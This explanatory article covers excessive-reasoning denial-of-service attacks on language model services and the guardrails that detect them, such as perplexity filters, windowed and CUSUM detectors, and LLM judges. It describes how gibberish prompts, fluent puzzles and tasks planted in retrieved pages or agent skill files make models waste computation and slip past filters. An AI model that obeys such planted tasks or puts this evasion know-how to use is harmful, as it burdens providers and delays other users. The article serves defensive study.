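# Guardrails against excessive-reasoning attacks on language model services: input filters, output monitors and filters that read both

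## What are excessive-reasoning attacks, and where can a service detect them?

An excessive-reasoning attack is an input meant to make a language model generate far more text than a legitimate request would, which the model's operator pays for. The attacker can send the input through the normal interface or leave it on a web page that the model will later read. Neither route requires a stolen password or a software flaw, because the damage comes from the length of the model's output. A steady, low rate of such requests also slows the service for everyone else. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced their own test server's throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

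Excessive-reasoning attacks are a kind of denial-of-service attack, which exhausts a service's resources until legitimate users can no longer get through. Traditional denial-of-service attacks flood a server with requests. An excessive-reasoning attack needs only a few because each request takes a lot of computation, so a provider that only counts requests will miss it. Research on the problem is recent, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) still describes it as an emerging area.

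A provider can add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that block, stop or flag a request. Where these checks could go and what they would detect there depend on how the model turns a prompt into a response.

### How a short prompt becomes a large bill

A language model reads and generates text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. It generates one token at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one and appends it to the text. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response. Generation continues until the model produces that token or the service cuts it off, so the length of a response isn't fixed beforehand.

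Li and colleagues divide a model's work on a request into two phases. In the prompt-processing phase, or prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass and stores intermediate results in a cache. In the generation phase, or decode, the model makes a separate pass for each new token, drawing on that cache. Generating a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand sequential passes, and the request occupies memory on the server's processors throughout.

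Reasoning models lengthen the second phase. Before the final answer, they generate a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which the model works through the problem, and the tokens of the trace require the same passes as the tokens of the answer. Depending on the prompt, the trace can run from a few hundred tokens for a plain question to tens of thousands for a hard one. Often only the provider sees it. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) note in *OVERTHINK* that OpenAI and Anthropic do not show these tokens to users, so two identical answers from the same model can differ widely in cost without any visible sign. The company that runs the model can inspect the trace for signs of an attack, but a developer who rents access to the model may see only the final answer.

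Services protect themselves with an output cap, the largest number of tokens they let one request generate. A model also has a context window, the most text it can handle at once, including the prompt. The length of a response is therefore the smallest of three numbers: the output cap, the room left in the context window after the prompt, and the length at which the model would stop on its own. An attack increases the third. The cap limits the loss from any one request, but it has to be high enough for honest users with difficult problems, so an attacker can use that many tokens too.

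For the cost of a request, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give a simple approximation:

cost ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here κ is the provider's cost per token, including processor time, energy and overheads. The formula underestimates the cost of very long responses. These models usually compare each new token with all the tokens before it, so part of the computation grows with the square of the response's length.

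The amplification ratio relates what comes out to what went in. It is the number of tokens generated (reasoning trace plus answer) divided by the number of tokens in the prompt. In the version of their attack with the shortest prompts, Liu and colleagues sent prompts of 60 tokens on average, and ten different models generated 17,096 tokens on average in return. The division gives a ratio of about 285. (Their own figure is 286.7, because they average the ratio over all samples.)

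The ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens measures the attacker's leverage, not the provider's loss. If a response runs to a fixed output cap, halving the prompt length doubles the ratio but barely changes the provider's bill. AutoDoS, an earlier attack that Liu and colleagues ran for comparison, used prompts of 5,215 tokens and drew out 11,585, a ratio of only 2.2. Its total of about 16,800 tokens is still close to the 17,200 for the attack with a ratio of 285. Prompt tokens are cheaper to process, so the two requests differ somewhat in cost, but by far less than their ratios do. The number of tokens generated is therefore the more useful measure for the provider.

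A service cannot reliably detect these attacks just by flagging every long response, because some legitimate questions also lead to long responses. In the same experiment, short factual questions from the SimpleQA test set led to 1,158 generated tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, led to 11,926. On some models, the competition problems led to almost as many tokens as the attack. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, generated 18,136 tokens on average for the competition problems and 20,195 for the attack prompts. A length limit strict enough to stop the attack on that model would also cut off a good part of the legitimate mathematics. Length is a better signal on OpenAI's GPT-5, which averaged 2,222 tokens for the competition problems and 9,746 for the attack prompts. In general, though, a provider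 has to look at the text to tell attacks from legitimate requests.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

Many people use these models through a subscription with a flat monthly fee and a message quota. Liu and colleagues base their account of the threat on such subscriptions, with ChatGPT Plus and SuperGrok as examples. The subscriber pays the same whether a message leads to 200 tokens or 20,000, and the provider bears the extra cost. An attacker can therefore cause the provider losses for a fixed fee, and can get around the message quota by holding several subscriptions.

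Kumar and colleagues describe a related case involving another party. A company builds a chatbot or coding assistant on somebody else's model, pays the model's owner by the token, and offers the product to its own users for free or at a flat rate. The company therefore pays for any extra reasoning. Kumar and colleagues quote prices of $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models on the market. At those rates, a 60-token prompt costs about a third of a cent, and 17,100 tokens of output cost about $4.60.

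The asymmetry is weaker where the attacker also pays by the token. Li and colleagues assume this, so their attacker has a limited budget. Such an attacker pays for the waste but can still take processor time and memory away from other customers. An attack can thus hurt a service by raising its expenses and by delaying other customers' requests, and flat pricing matters only for the expenses.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, classifies the general weakness behind excessive-reasoning attacks as "Unbounded Consumption", the tenth entry in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the weakness occurs when an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is a run of the model. The entry also covers floods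 of requests, oversized inputs and attempts to copy a model through its answers. Excessive-reasoning attacks fit best under its category of resource-intensive queries, which drain a system because they are unusually demanding to process.

The remedies on that page are mostly limits, such as a maximum input size, a per-user request quota and a timeout for long operations, along with monitoring resource use for unusual patterns. Several do little against the attacks described above. A prompt of 60 tokens passes any sensible limit on input size. Li and colleagues give ten requests per minute as a typical quota, but performance on their test server had already degraded at five. Timeouts and usage monitoring are still relevant, but they respond only to the amount of computation, not to the content of the text.

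OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August 2026, and the category rose from tenth place to sixth (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). Invicti, a security vendor, describes the revised entry in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) as centred on the gap between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the provider, with reasoning models among the causes. According to Invicti, OWASP also considers a limit on the number of requests insufficient by itself and asks for controls that count tokens.

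### What traces the attacks leave

The published attacks fall into three main groups, based on what a reader could notice in the prompt or the response. This matters more for detection than how the attacker arrived at the prompt.

**Meaningless token strings.** Some attack prompts consist of, or contain, a sequence of tokens that is meaningless to a human reader. Liu and colleagues count GCG-DoS, Engorgio and an attack by Si and colleagues among these gibberish prompts. A service can detect the gibberish before the model generates a response. A common test is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and gibberish scores high on it. GCG-DoS also aims to produce repetitive output, so a service can check the response for repetition too.

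Gibberish in a prompt suggests an attack, but the attack may not work. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models generated an average of 282 to 731 tokens in response to Engorgio prompts, depending on the version, which was fewer than they generated for short factual questions. Engorgio relies on access to a model's internals, which the tests did not allow. Catching every Engorgio prompt in that setting would have saved the provider hardly any computation.

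**Irrelevant hard tasks in material the model reads.** In the attack by Kumar and colleagues, the attacker plants a demanding task in a web page, document or code repository that an application fetches to answer an honest user's question. The task is unrelated to the question, which the attacker leaves unchanged. The model works through the task in its reasoning trace and then answers the question correctly. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the attack increased reasoning by up to 46 times.

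Here each sentence of the input is normal language, and the answer shows no sign of the attack. A detector could look for a passage that is unrelated to the question, or a reasoning trace that is mostly about something nobody asked. The person who sent the request is also a victim, so suspending their account would punish the wrong party.

**Fluent puzzles.** The attack by Liu and colleagues uses a short, coherent puzzle as the prompt, and the response looks like a long attempt to solve it. Neither contains nonsense or a passage that doesn't belong. The guardrails in their tests flagged fewer than 2% of these prompts. A service can use little besides the response's length to detect the attack, and the competition problems showed that length can be a weak signal.

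The fluent puzzles also expose a weakness in the definition of an excessive-reasoning attack, which is an input *meant* to waste computation. The text of a prompt does not show the sender's intent. Someone who enjoys logic puzzles could send the same prompt and want the answer. One such puzzle therefore does not prove an attack, although a few hundred from related accounts would be harder to explain.

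A benign prompt can also cause a runaway response. The model may start repeating the same material without making progress, often until it reaches the output cap. This failure, called degenerate repetition, wastes as much of the provider's computation as an attack that produces a response of the same length.

In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, response lengths varied widely even for harmless prompts. They ran each prompt three times. On Nemotron-3, an open reasoning model from Nvidia, the short factual questions produced 4,464 tokens on average, but for a typical question the longest of the three runs exceeded the shortest by about 7,700 tokens. Occasional loops could explain a spread that large, as could an occasional long search for an obscure fact, and we can't tell which from the averages. In either case, a service that treats every overlong response as an attack will flag honest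 users, while a check that stops loops is useful even without attackers.

### Three places to look

Liu and colleagues assume that a provider deploys guardrails against excessive reasoning, and classify these guardrails by what they examine as input-wise, output-wise or input-output based. These are more commonly called input filters, output monitors and input-output filters.

| Guardrail | What it reads | When it can act | What it looks for |
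|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt only | Before generation starts | Meaningless or gibberish text |
| Output monitor | The reasoning trace and answer only | During or after generation | Anomalies such as degenerate repetition |
| Input-output filter | Prompt and response together | Once there is a response to read | Suspicious content in the full exchange, as judged by another language model |

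The earlier a service detects an attack, the more computation it can save. An input filter that blocks a prompt saves all the computation the response would have used. An output monitor can prevent only the tokens that the model has not yet generated. If it waits for the end of the response, it saves nothing on that request, though the provider can still use the result to restrict the sender. An input-output filter usually saves nothing on the request either, and it also requires running a second model over a text that may be very long.

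Liu and colleagues also argue theoretically that both the prompt and the response matter for detection. They treat detection as a statistical test on prompt-response pairs, with one probability distribution for honest traffic and another for attacks. The further apart the two distributions are, the fewer errors the best possible test makes. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits into one part for the prompt and one for the response. An attacker who wants to avoid detection must therefore keep both prompts and responses close to normal.

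In the standard form of that split, the response part measures the difference that remains once the prompt is known. But the same model generates the response whoever sent the prompt, so a given prompt produces the same distribution of responses for an attacker as for an honest user. An ideal input filter would therefore gain nothing from also reading the response. Real input filters fall far short of this ideal because they cannot predict from a 60-token prompt that a particular model will generate 17,000 tokens in reply, whereas an output monitor can observe the length directly. The practical case for reading responses rests on the limits of input filters, and it is strongest for prompts that look harmless.

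Two numbers measure how well a guardrail works. The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of degenerate responses, that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest requests, or of healthy responses, that it flags. Neither means much without the other, because a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong, because honest requests normally far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million honest requests and a thousand attacks in a day, and its guardrail has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 950 attacks and 10,000 honest requests, so more than nine out of ten flags are wrong. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the service does with flagged requests. Refusing 10,000 honest requests a day would be a serious problem, but most of the affected users would not notice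 a lower output cap.

Published detection rates may count different things. An input filter's rate is normally the share of attack prompts it detects, while an output monitor's may be the share of looping responses it detects, whatever caused the loops. A monitor can therefore find every loop in a test set and still miss all the fluent puzzles, because the responses to them may not repeat anything.

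## How does an input filter recognise a gibberish prompt?

Most input filters for gibberish use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Much of the research on these filters concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a meaningless suffix to a forbidden request, and the best-known suffixes come from a search method called GCG. Attacks like GCG-DoS, which is named after that method, put the same kind of gibberish in the prompt, so the filters should detect them too. Liu and colleagues call such prompts trivially detectable.

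### Scoring the prompt

The filter needs a scoring model, which can be a small separate model or the same model that will answer the request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019. The filter splits the prompt into tokens and runs the scoring model over them in a single pass. At each position, the filter looks up the probability that the scoring model gave to the token that comes next in the prompt. It then combines these values into the perplexity of the prompt:

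PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the scoring model gives the i-th token based on the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by n makes prompts of different lengths comparable. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to picking each token from twenty equally likely options, each with a probability of 1/20. Fluent text with an average negative log-probability of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, while gibberish with an average of 9 has a perplexity of about 8,100.

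The filter then compares the perplexity with a threshold. It sends prompts below the threshold to the main model and either blocks or escalates those above it. Escalation can mean a slower, more careful check or a lower output cap. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) favour escalation in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One option they tested is having another language model paraphrase the suspicious prompt. A paraphrase should preserve the meaning of an honest request but fail to reproduce a meaningless string exactly, so a user whose prompt the filter flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

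A provider that uses its own model for scoring gets the probabilities with almost no extra computation, because the prefill phase already produces them. A developer who rents a model through an interface that returns only text needs a separate scoring model.

Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. Models split text into tokens differently and learn from different material, so their perplexity values are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out. A threshold chosen for GPT-2 therefore can't be reused with another scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-generated text, compares GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a larger model with more varied training data, and reports that GPT-2's estimates were weaker and less stable for languages other than English. A service with users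 in many countries therefore needs a scoring model trained on their languages.

Very short prompts are hard to score because a single odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 137. Doubling one letter ("goodd") raises it to 1,045. A one-token prompt may have no perplexity, since there is no earlier token to predict it from. Alon and Kamfonas found dozens of one-token prompts in real conversations, including "Hi", "yes" and "continue". A filter needs a separate rule for such prompts and can safely let them through.

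### Setting the threshold

A provider can set the threshold without any examples of attacks. It scores a large sample of legitimate prompts and chooses a threshold that flags an acceptable share of them. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 legitimate prompts have a perplexity above 3,000. A threshold of 3,000 then gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, as long as future traffic resembles the sample. The provider does need attack prompts to measure the detection rate.

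*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows how well perplexity can identify gibberish. A fingerprint is a secret query that lets a model's owner recognise a stolen copy by its answer, and some fingerprinting schemes use gibberish queries. The paper tests whether a thief could refuse these queries without refusing real users. It compares the perplexity of 128 gibberish fingerprints with that of real queries from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Perplexity computed with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, separated the two groups almost perfectly.

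The same study gives a theoretical reason for using perplexity. Suppose a filter must decide whether a string consists of tokens picked completely at random or of text from a reference model. The best statistical test compares the string's probability under each assumption. All random strings of the same length are equally probable, so the result depends only on the probability under the reference model, which perplexity measures. Attack strings aren't completely random, so the argument holds only approximately.

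Regular prompts are harder to separate from attacks in a broader sample. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 regular prompts from seven sources, including reading-comprehension questions, requests for code and people's conversations with GPT-4. They compared these with 1,407 machine-generated prompts with GCG suffixes and 79 jailbreaks written by people. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. However, some regular prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, and no single threshold blocked every attack while letting every regular prompt through.

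They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the detection rate) and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A threshold of 400 scored 83.3% and a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%. Alon and Kamfonas then trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and the score rose to 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 written by people, which were fluent. A calculation from the published scores suggests that it raised about one false alarm among some 26,000 regular test prompts.

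Length helps because many of the regular prompts with extreme perplexity were very short, while adding a suffix makes a prompt longer. The classifier can therefore accept a high perplexity in a short prompt and flag the same value in a longer one. This could be a weakness against excessive-reasoning attacks, where attackers benefit from keeping prompts short. A provider would need to include short gibberish prompts in the training data. False alarms, which were very rare in the test, may also be more common in practice, since the regular test prompts came from the same seven sources as the training prompts. Two-thirds of them came from a single dataset made for training models to follow instructions.

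### Finding gibberish in part of a prompt

A short stretch of gibberish can barely raise the perplexity of a long prompt. For example, a prompt might have 480 fluent tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is (480 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 500 = 3.24, which gives a perplexity of about 25.5. The fluent part alone has a perplexity of about 20, and ordinary prompts differ from one another by much more than these two values do.

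Windowed perplexity avoids this dilution. The filter divides the prompt into short stretches, or windows, computes the perplexity of each, and flags the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. The result depends on the width of the window and on how well it lines up with the gibberish:

| Tokens scored | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt, 500 tokens | 3.24 | about 25.5 |
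| 100 tokens, including all 20 gibberish tokens | 4.2 | about 67 |
| 20 tokens, half of them gibberish | 6 | about 403 |
| 20 tokens, all of them gibberish | 9 | about 8,100 |

If the windows don't overlap, a boundary may fall in the middle of the gibberish, as in the third row. Overlapping windows solve this with little extra computation, because the filter already has the probability of every token and only needs to take more averages.

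Narrow windows, by contrast, can cause false alarms, because a rare name or a typo can dominate a window of five tokens. A long prompt also has more windows that could trigger one. If an honest window exceeds the threshold 0.1% of the time, a 500-token prompt with 25 separate windows has about a 2.5% chance that at least one will exceed it, assuming the windows are independent. A provider should therefore set the threshold using the highest window score from each honest prompt, not the scores of all windows pooled together.

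Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on GCG suffixes of 20 tokens. They used five open chat models, most with about seven billion parameters, and each model scored the prompts itself. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests without suffixes. The windowed filter used windows of 10 tokens. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the others, while the windowed filter missed none. Dilution made little difference, probably because the requests were only about a sentence long and the suffix made up much of the prompt.

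The windows did help when Jain and colleagues used suffixes tuned for lower perplexity. Nearly all of these got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. These tuned suffixes had also lost most of their effect as jailbreaks. Windows of 10 tokens worked best on average across suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens.

These detection rates came with many false alarms. The whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models. The windowed filter flagged 8.9% on average, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Harmful requests were evidently a poor substitute for ordinary traffic, which is more varied. Jain and colleagues concluded that refusing so many honest users would be untenable, and that such a filter is more useful for escalating prompts or identifying malicious accounts.

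In *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set their threshold the same way but got very different results. They used Llama-2-7B as the scoring model and took the highest perplexity of any harmful request in another collection, JailbreakBench. Their whole-prompt filter let through 62% of GCG attacks, but it had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 13 guardrails compared on a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The threshold was probably too high, though the scoring model and attack prompts also differed. One strange prompt in the reference set can raise a threshold based on the maximum. A percentile of honest traffic, as in the example with 100,000 prompts, is less sensitive to such outliers.

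Dilution matters most when an application adds documents or emails to the user's question. The filter can score each of these separately from the question. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such a filter for emails that Google's Gemini models retrieve, which might contain an attacker's hidden instructions. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. Scoring the documents separately also shows the provider where the gibberish came from, which matters if the user is a victim of the attack.

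### Looking at individual tokens

Any fixed window width suits some attacks better than others, so recent methods classify individual tokens instead. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* labels each token as normal or adversarial based on its probability and context. Context helps because gibberish tends to come in unbroken runs. A single improbable token between probable ones is more likely to be a name or a typo.

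Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use a running sum called CUSUM, which engineers have long used to detect lasting changes in a series of measurements. Their measurement is entropy, which describes how uncertain the model is about the next token:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. It is calculated only from the model's predictions for the next token, so unlike perplexity, it does not depend on which token actually follows.

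The detector needs to know what level of entropy is normal. It gets this from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that come before every user message. For each token in the user's message, it subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt and divides by a measure of the spread. The result, Zₜ, is positive when the model is more uncertain than usual. The detector then updates its running sum:

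Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The detector raises an alarm when the running sum W reaches a threshold h. The constant k can be set above zero to stop small fluctuations from building up, but the main experiments use k = 0. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a suffix raises Z to 0.6 on every token. No single token stands out, but after 17 tokens W is 10.2 and the detector raises an alarm. Negative values of Z reduce W, but W never falls below zero, so a long fluent opening cannot offset a suffix that comes later. The detector can also estimate where the suffix begins, which is the token after W was last zero.

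Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 honest prompts for each of six open models. They chose honest prompts with about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity did no better than guessing. On LLaMA-2-7B, the best windowed filter had an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 0.74, and the running sum had 0.82. On Vicuna-7B, the two methods were practically tied. The best window width ranged from 1 to 15 tokens across the models.

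The running sum contributed more to the improvement than entropy did. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the running sum to the negative log-probabilities that perplexity already uses, the score on LLaMA-2-7B rose to 0.87. A provider with a windowed filter could therefore replace the windows with the running sum and keep the same token scores. Only 200 of the 1,012 attacks were GCG suffixes, and most of the others were fluent, so the test was much harder than detecting gibberish. The gain on gibberish alone may be smaller, because windowed filters already detect it well.

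### Filters that need no neural network

Some filters compute perplexity without running a scoring model. They estimate token probabilities from a table of how often each n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, occurs in a large body of text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* proposes this approach, partly because the perplexity values then don't depend on a particular language model. Looking up a short run of tokens is also very fast.

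*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a simpler test that calculates the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually give a string its own token only if it was common in their training data. A common word may therefore be a single token, while the same word in a cipher breaks into several short ones. A low average suggests encoded or scrambled text. The filter requires no training and almost no computation.

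The characters-per-token filter is designed for encoded prompts and would probably miss some of the gibberish in excessive-reasoning attacks. For example, it would let through a string of common words in a meaningless order, because such a string has a normal number of characters per token. The string's perplexity would still be high.

### Trained classifiers and language models as checkers

Some filters use a small classifier instead of a perplexity threshold. LLM Guard, an open-source library of checks for language model applications, includes one. The classifier is a small language model trained on texts labelled as meaningful or meaningless. It estimates the probability that each new prompt is gibberish, and the application blocks the prompt if that probability exceeds a chosen value.

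The accuracy of such a classifier depends on its training examples. Random keystrokes are easy to generate, but attack strings often contain real words, code fragments and punctuation, so a classifier trained mainly on keystrokes may miss them. The training data also needs to include legitimate prompts with code, formulas or several languages, or the classifier may treat them as gibberish.

The other option is to use a general language model to judge whether the prompt means anything. Otoroshi, a gateway between applications and language models, offers this check. According to Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains gibberish guardrail*, the gateway sends the text with a fixed instruction to a second language model, which returns "true" if the text is meaningful and "false" if it is gibberish. If the result is "false", the gateway blocks the message and returns an error. The operator can apply the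 check to prompts, responses or both, and must use a different model provider from the main one.

Using a model to check whether a prompt has a meaning requires no training data or threshold, and a capable model can recognise meaning in many languages and formats. However, Cloud APIM gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and its example of gibberish is a run of random keystrokes, which is about the easiest case to recognise. The checking model also has to process the attack prompt, but because its answer is a single word, the operator can limit its output to a few tokens, which prevents an attacker from using the check itself to waste computation. The filter checks only whether the prompt has a meaning, not whether the sender intends to waste computation.

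### Delay, cost and training data

The filter runs on every request, including legitimate ones, so even a little computation per request adds up. With a small scoring model, the added computation is negligible compared with generating a response. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so scoring a 60-token prompt with the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, takes about 15 billion operations. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 trillion operations to generate a 1,000-token response, over 4,000 times as many.

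| Filter | Extra computation for each prompt | What the provider has to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity from the main model | Almost none | Honest prompts for the threshold |
| Perplexity from a separate model | One pass of the scoring model | Honest prompts for the threshold |
| N-gram table | Table look-ups | A large body of text and honest prompts |
| Characters per token | Counting | Honest prompts for the threshold |
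| Small trained classifier | One pass of a small model | Labelled meaningful and meaningless texts |
| Language model asked about meaning | One pass of a larger model and a short answer | Nothing, apart from examples for testing |

Wang and colleagues measured jailbreak guardrails, but a gibberish filter of the same size and design should add similar delay and use similar memory. The perplexity filter added negligible delay but needed about as much graphics-processor memory as Llama Guard, Meta's language model for safety checks, because both ran on a model with seven billion parameters. Prompt Guard, a trained classifier with 86 million parameters, added almost no delay or memory use. The slowest input filter was a version of GuardReasoner, which generates a chain of reasoning before its verdict. A provider that uses a language model to detect gibberish should therefore choose one that gives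 its verdict without reasoning first.

Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard added almost no delay as an input filter, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured about half a second per prompt on an Nvidia H100 processor. Unlike Alshaalan and Rodrigues, Wang and colleagues compared total response times with and without the guardrail, so any prompt it blocked counted as time saved.

A provider can run a slow check on fewer prompts by first using a faster one to decide which prompts need it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, and sent only those with a high running sum to Llama Guard. This avoided 42% of calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 34% to the second, with no loss in the F1 score. The best windowed filters for each version avoided only 18% and 14%. The honest prompts in this test had unusually high perplexity, so with more typical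 traffic the faster filter might send even fewer of them to the slow check.

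## Which attacks does an input filter miss, and which honest prompts does it block?

A provider that relies on a perplexity filter assumes that improbable prompts are meaningless, and that meaningless prompts are attacks that would take a lot of computation to answer. Both assumptions can fail, because a prompt can be improbable, meaningless or an attack of this kind without being either of the other two.

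### Meaningless, improbable and expensive prompts

A prompt is meaningless if a human reader can't make sense of it. It is improbable if the scoring model gives its tokens low probabilities, and expensive if it makes the answering model generate a lot of text.

| Prompt | Meaningless | Improbable | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common word, repeated forty times | Yes | No | No |
| A software licence key and the question "Which product is this for?" | No | Yes | No |
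| A problem from the AIME mathematics competition | No | No | Yes |
| An Engorgio attack prompt, sent to a model whose internals the attacker can't access | Yes | Yes | No |

A prompt that repeats one word has low perplexity, because after a few repetitions the scoring model gives the next one a high probability. The answering model would probably just reply with a question about what the user wants. A licence key raises the perplexity of a sensible question with a short answer, because no scoring model can predict the key's characters.

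The last two rows come from tests by Liu and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The model generated an average of 12,662 tokens for the AIME problems and 199 for the Engorgio prompts. The researchers' input filter flagged every Engorgio prompt and none of the AIME problems.

An input filter mostly misses attacks that make the model use a lot of compute but whose text is not improbable, and the honest prompts it blocks are mostly meaningful ones with improbable wording.

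### Fluent puzzles

A stricter perplexity threshold does little to stop fluent prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak prompts at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that succeeded as jailbreaks. The paper attributes the failure to how people deploy such detectors, not to their design, since they do work against the gibberish they were built for. Fluent puzzles should also get through, because perplexity depends only on how predictable the wording is.

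An LLM judge, a language model that classifies text, can evaluate the request in a prompt, but a request to solve a puzzle is legitimate. The input filter tested by Liu and colleagues included a judge to detect attempts to cause excessive reasoning, but the filter missed nearly all the fluent puzzles.

A provider could instead try to predict how long the model will reason about a prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate this from the model's internal state just after it has read the prompt. Given two puzzles it had not seen in training, the network picked the one with the longer response about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well on a second model without being trained on it. They did not test it as a guardrail, and they left out responses that reached the length limit, which are the ones a provider most wants to predict. Even a perfect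 predictor could not identify an attack, because it would also flag honest prompts that need long reasoning, such as competition problems. It could still help a service decide how many tokens to allow.

### Is ThinkTrap a gibberish attack?

Researchers disagree about how visible ThinkTrap, the attack by Li and colleagues, is to an input filter. Liu and colleagues class it as stealthy, meaning that both its prompts and the responses resemble normal language. They give no reason for the label and did not include ThinkTrap in their detection tests. The table with this label is also inconsistent with their text. In the table, they mark the attack by Kumar and colleagues as satisfying the amplification requirement, but in the text they criticise it for needing long inputs, which lower the amplification ratio.

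The text of the ThinkTrap paper doesn't quote any sample prompts, so readers can't check whether they make sense, but its description suggests they are gibberish. Each prompt is 20 tokens long, and Li and colleagues selected prompts only by the length of the response, without requiring them to be readable. They call the attack stealthy mainly because it sends requests slowly enough to stay within rate limits.

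Li and colleagues tested a repetition detector for responses and a scheduler that stops any one request from occupying the processors for long, but they did not test a perplexity filter. The closest evidence on perplexity filters comes from *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), where a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of real user prompts caught every prompt from a random method similar to ThinkTrap's. That result may not apply to the prompts that Li and colleagues used.

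ThinkTrap therefore probably belongs with the gibberish attacks, but there appears to be no published test of a perplexity filter on its original prompts. Such a filter could still miss them if it is lenient with short prompts, as the classifier by Alon and Kamfonas may be. Kumar and colleagues note that attackers who use methods like ThinkTrap have to query the target model repeatedly while they search for a prompt, which leaves a pattern that a provider could detect.

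### Tasks planted in retrieved documents

A filter that reads only the user's message can't detect the attack by Kumar and colleagues, because the planted task is in the pages or files that the application retrieves.

Coding agents, which read and edit files for the user, have the same problem throughout their work because they open new files long after the filter has checked the user's message. Kumar and colleagues planted a task in a skill file, which holds instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. With OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, average reasoning rose from 722 tokens to 9,175.

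A provider can extend the filter to retrieved text, but perplexity will only reveal planted text that is gibberish. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of fluent passages planted to degrade a system's answers, and of honest passages from three collections. The planted passage scored higher than the honest one in 55% of comparisons for general search questions and 76% for questions that draw on several documents. With a useful signal, it would score higher nearly every time.

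For financial questions, the figure was only 20%. The planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the honest ones. A filter that flagged high perplexity missed every planted passage in this collection. Flagging low perplexity instead would have removed some of the most reliable honest passages.

Kumar and colleagues also tried other kinds of guardrail, Llama Guard and the commercial products Lakera and GA Guard, and none of them flagged the planted tasks. These guardrails look for harmful requests or typical signs of manipulation, and the planted tasks contain neither.

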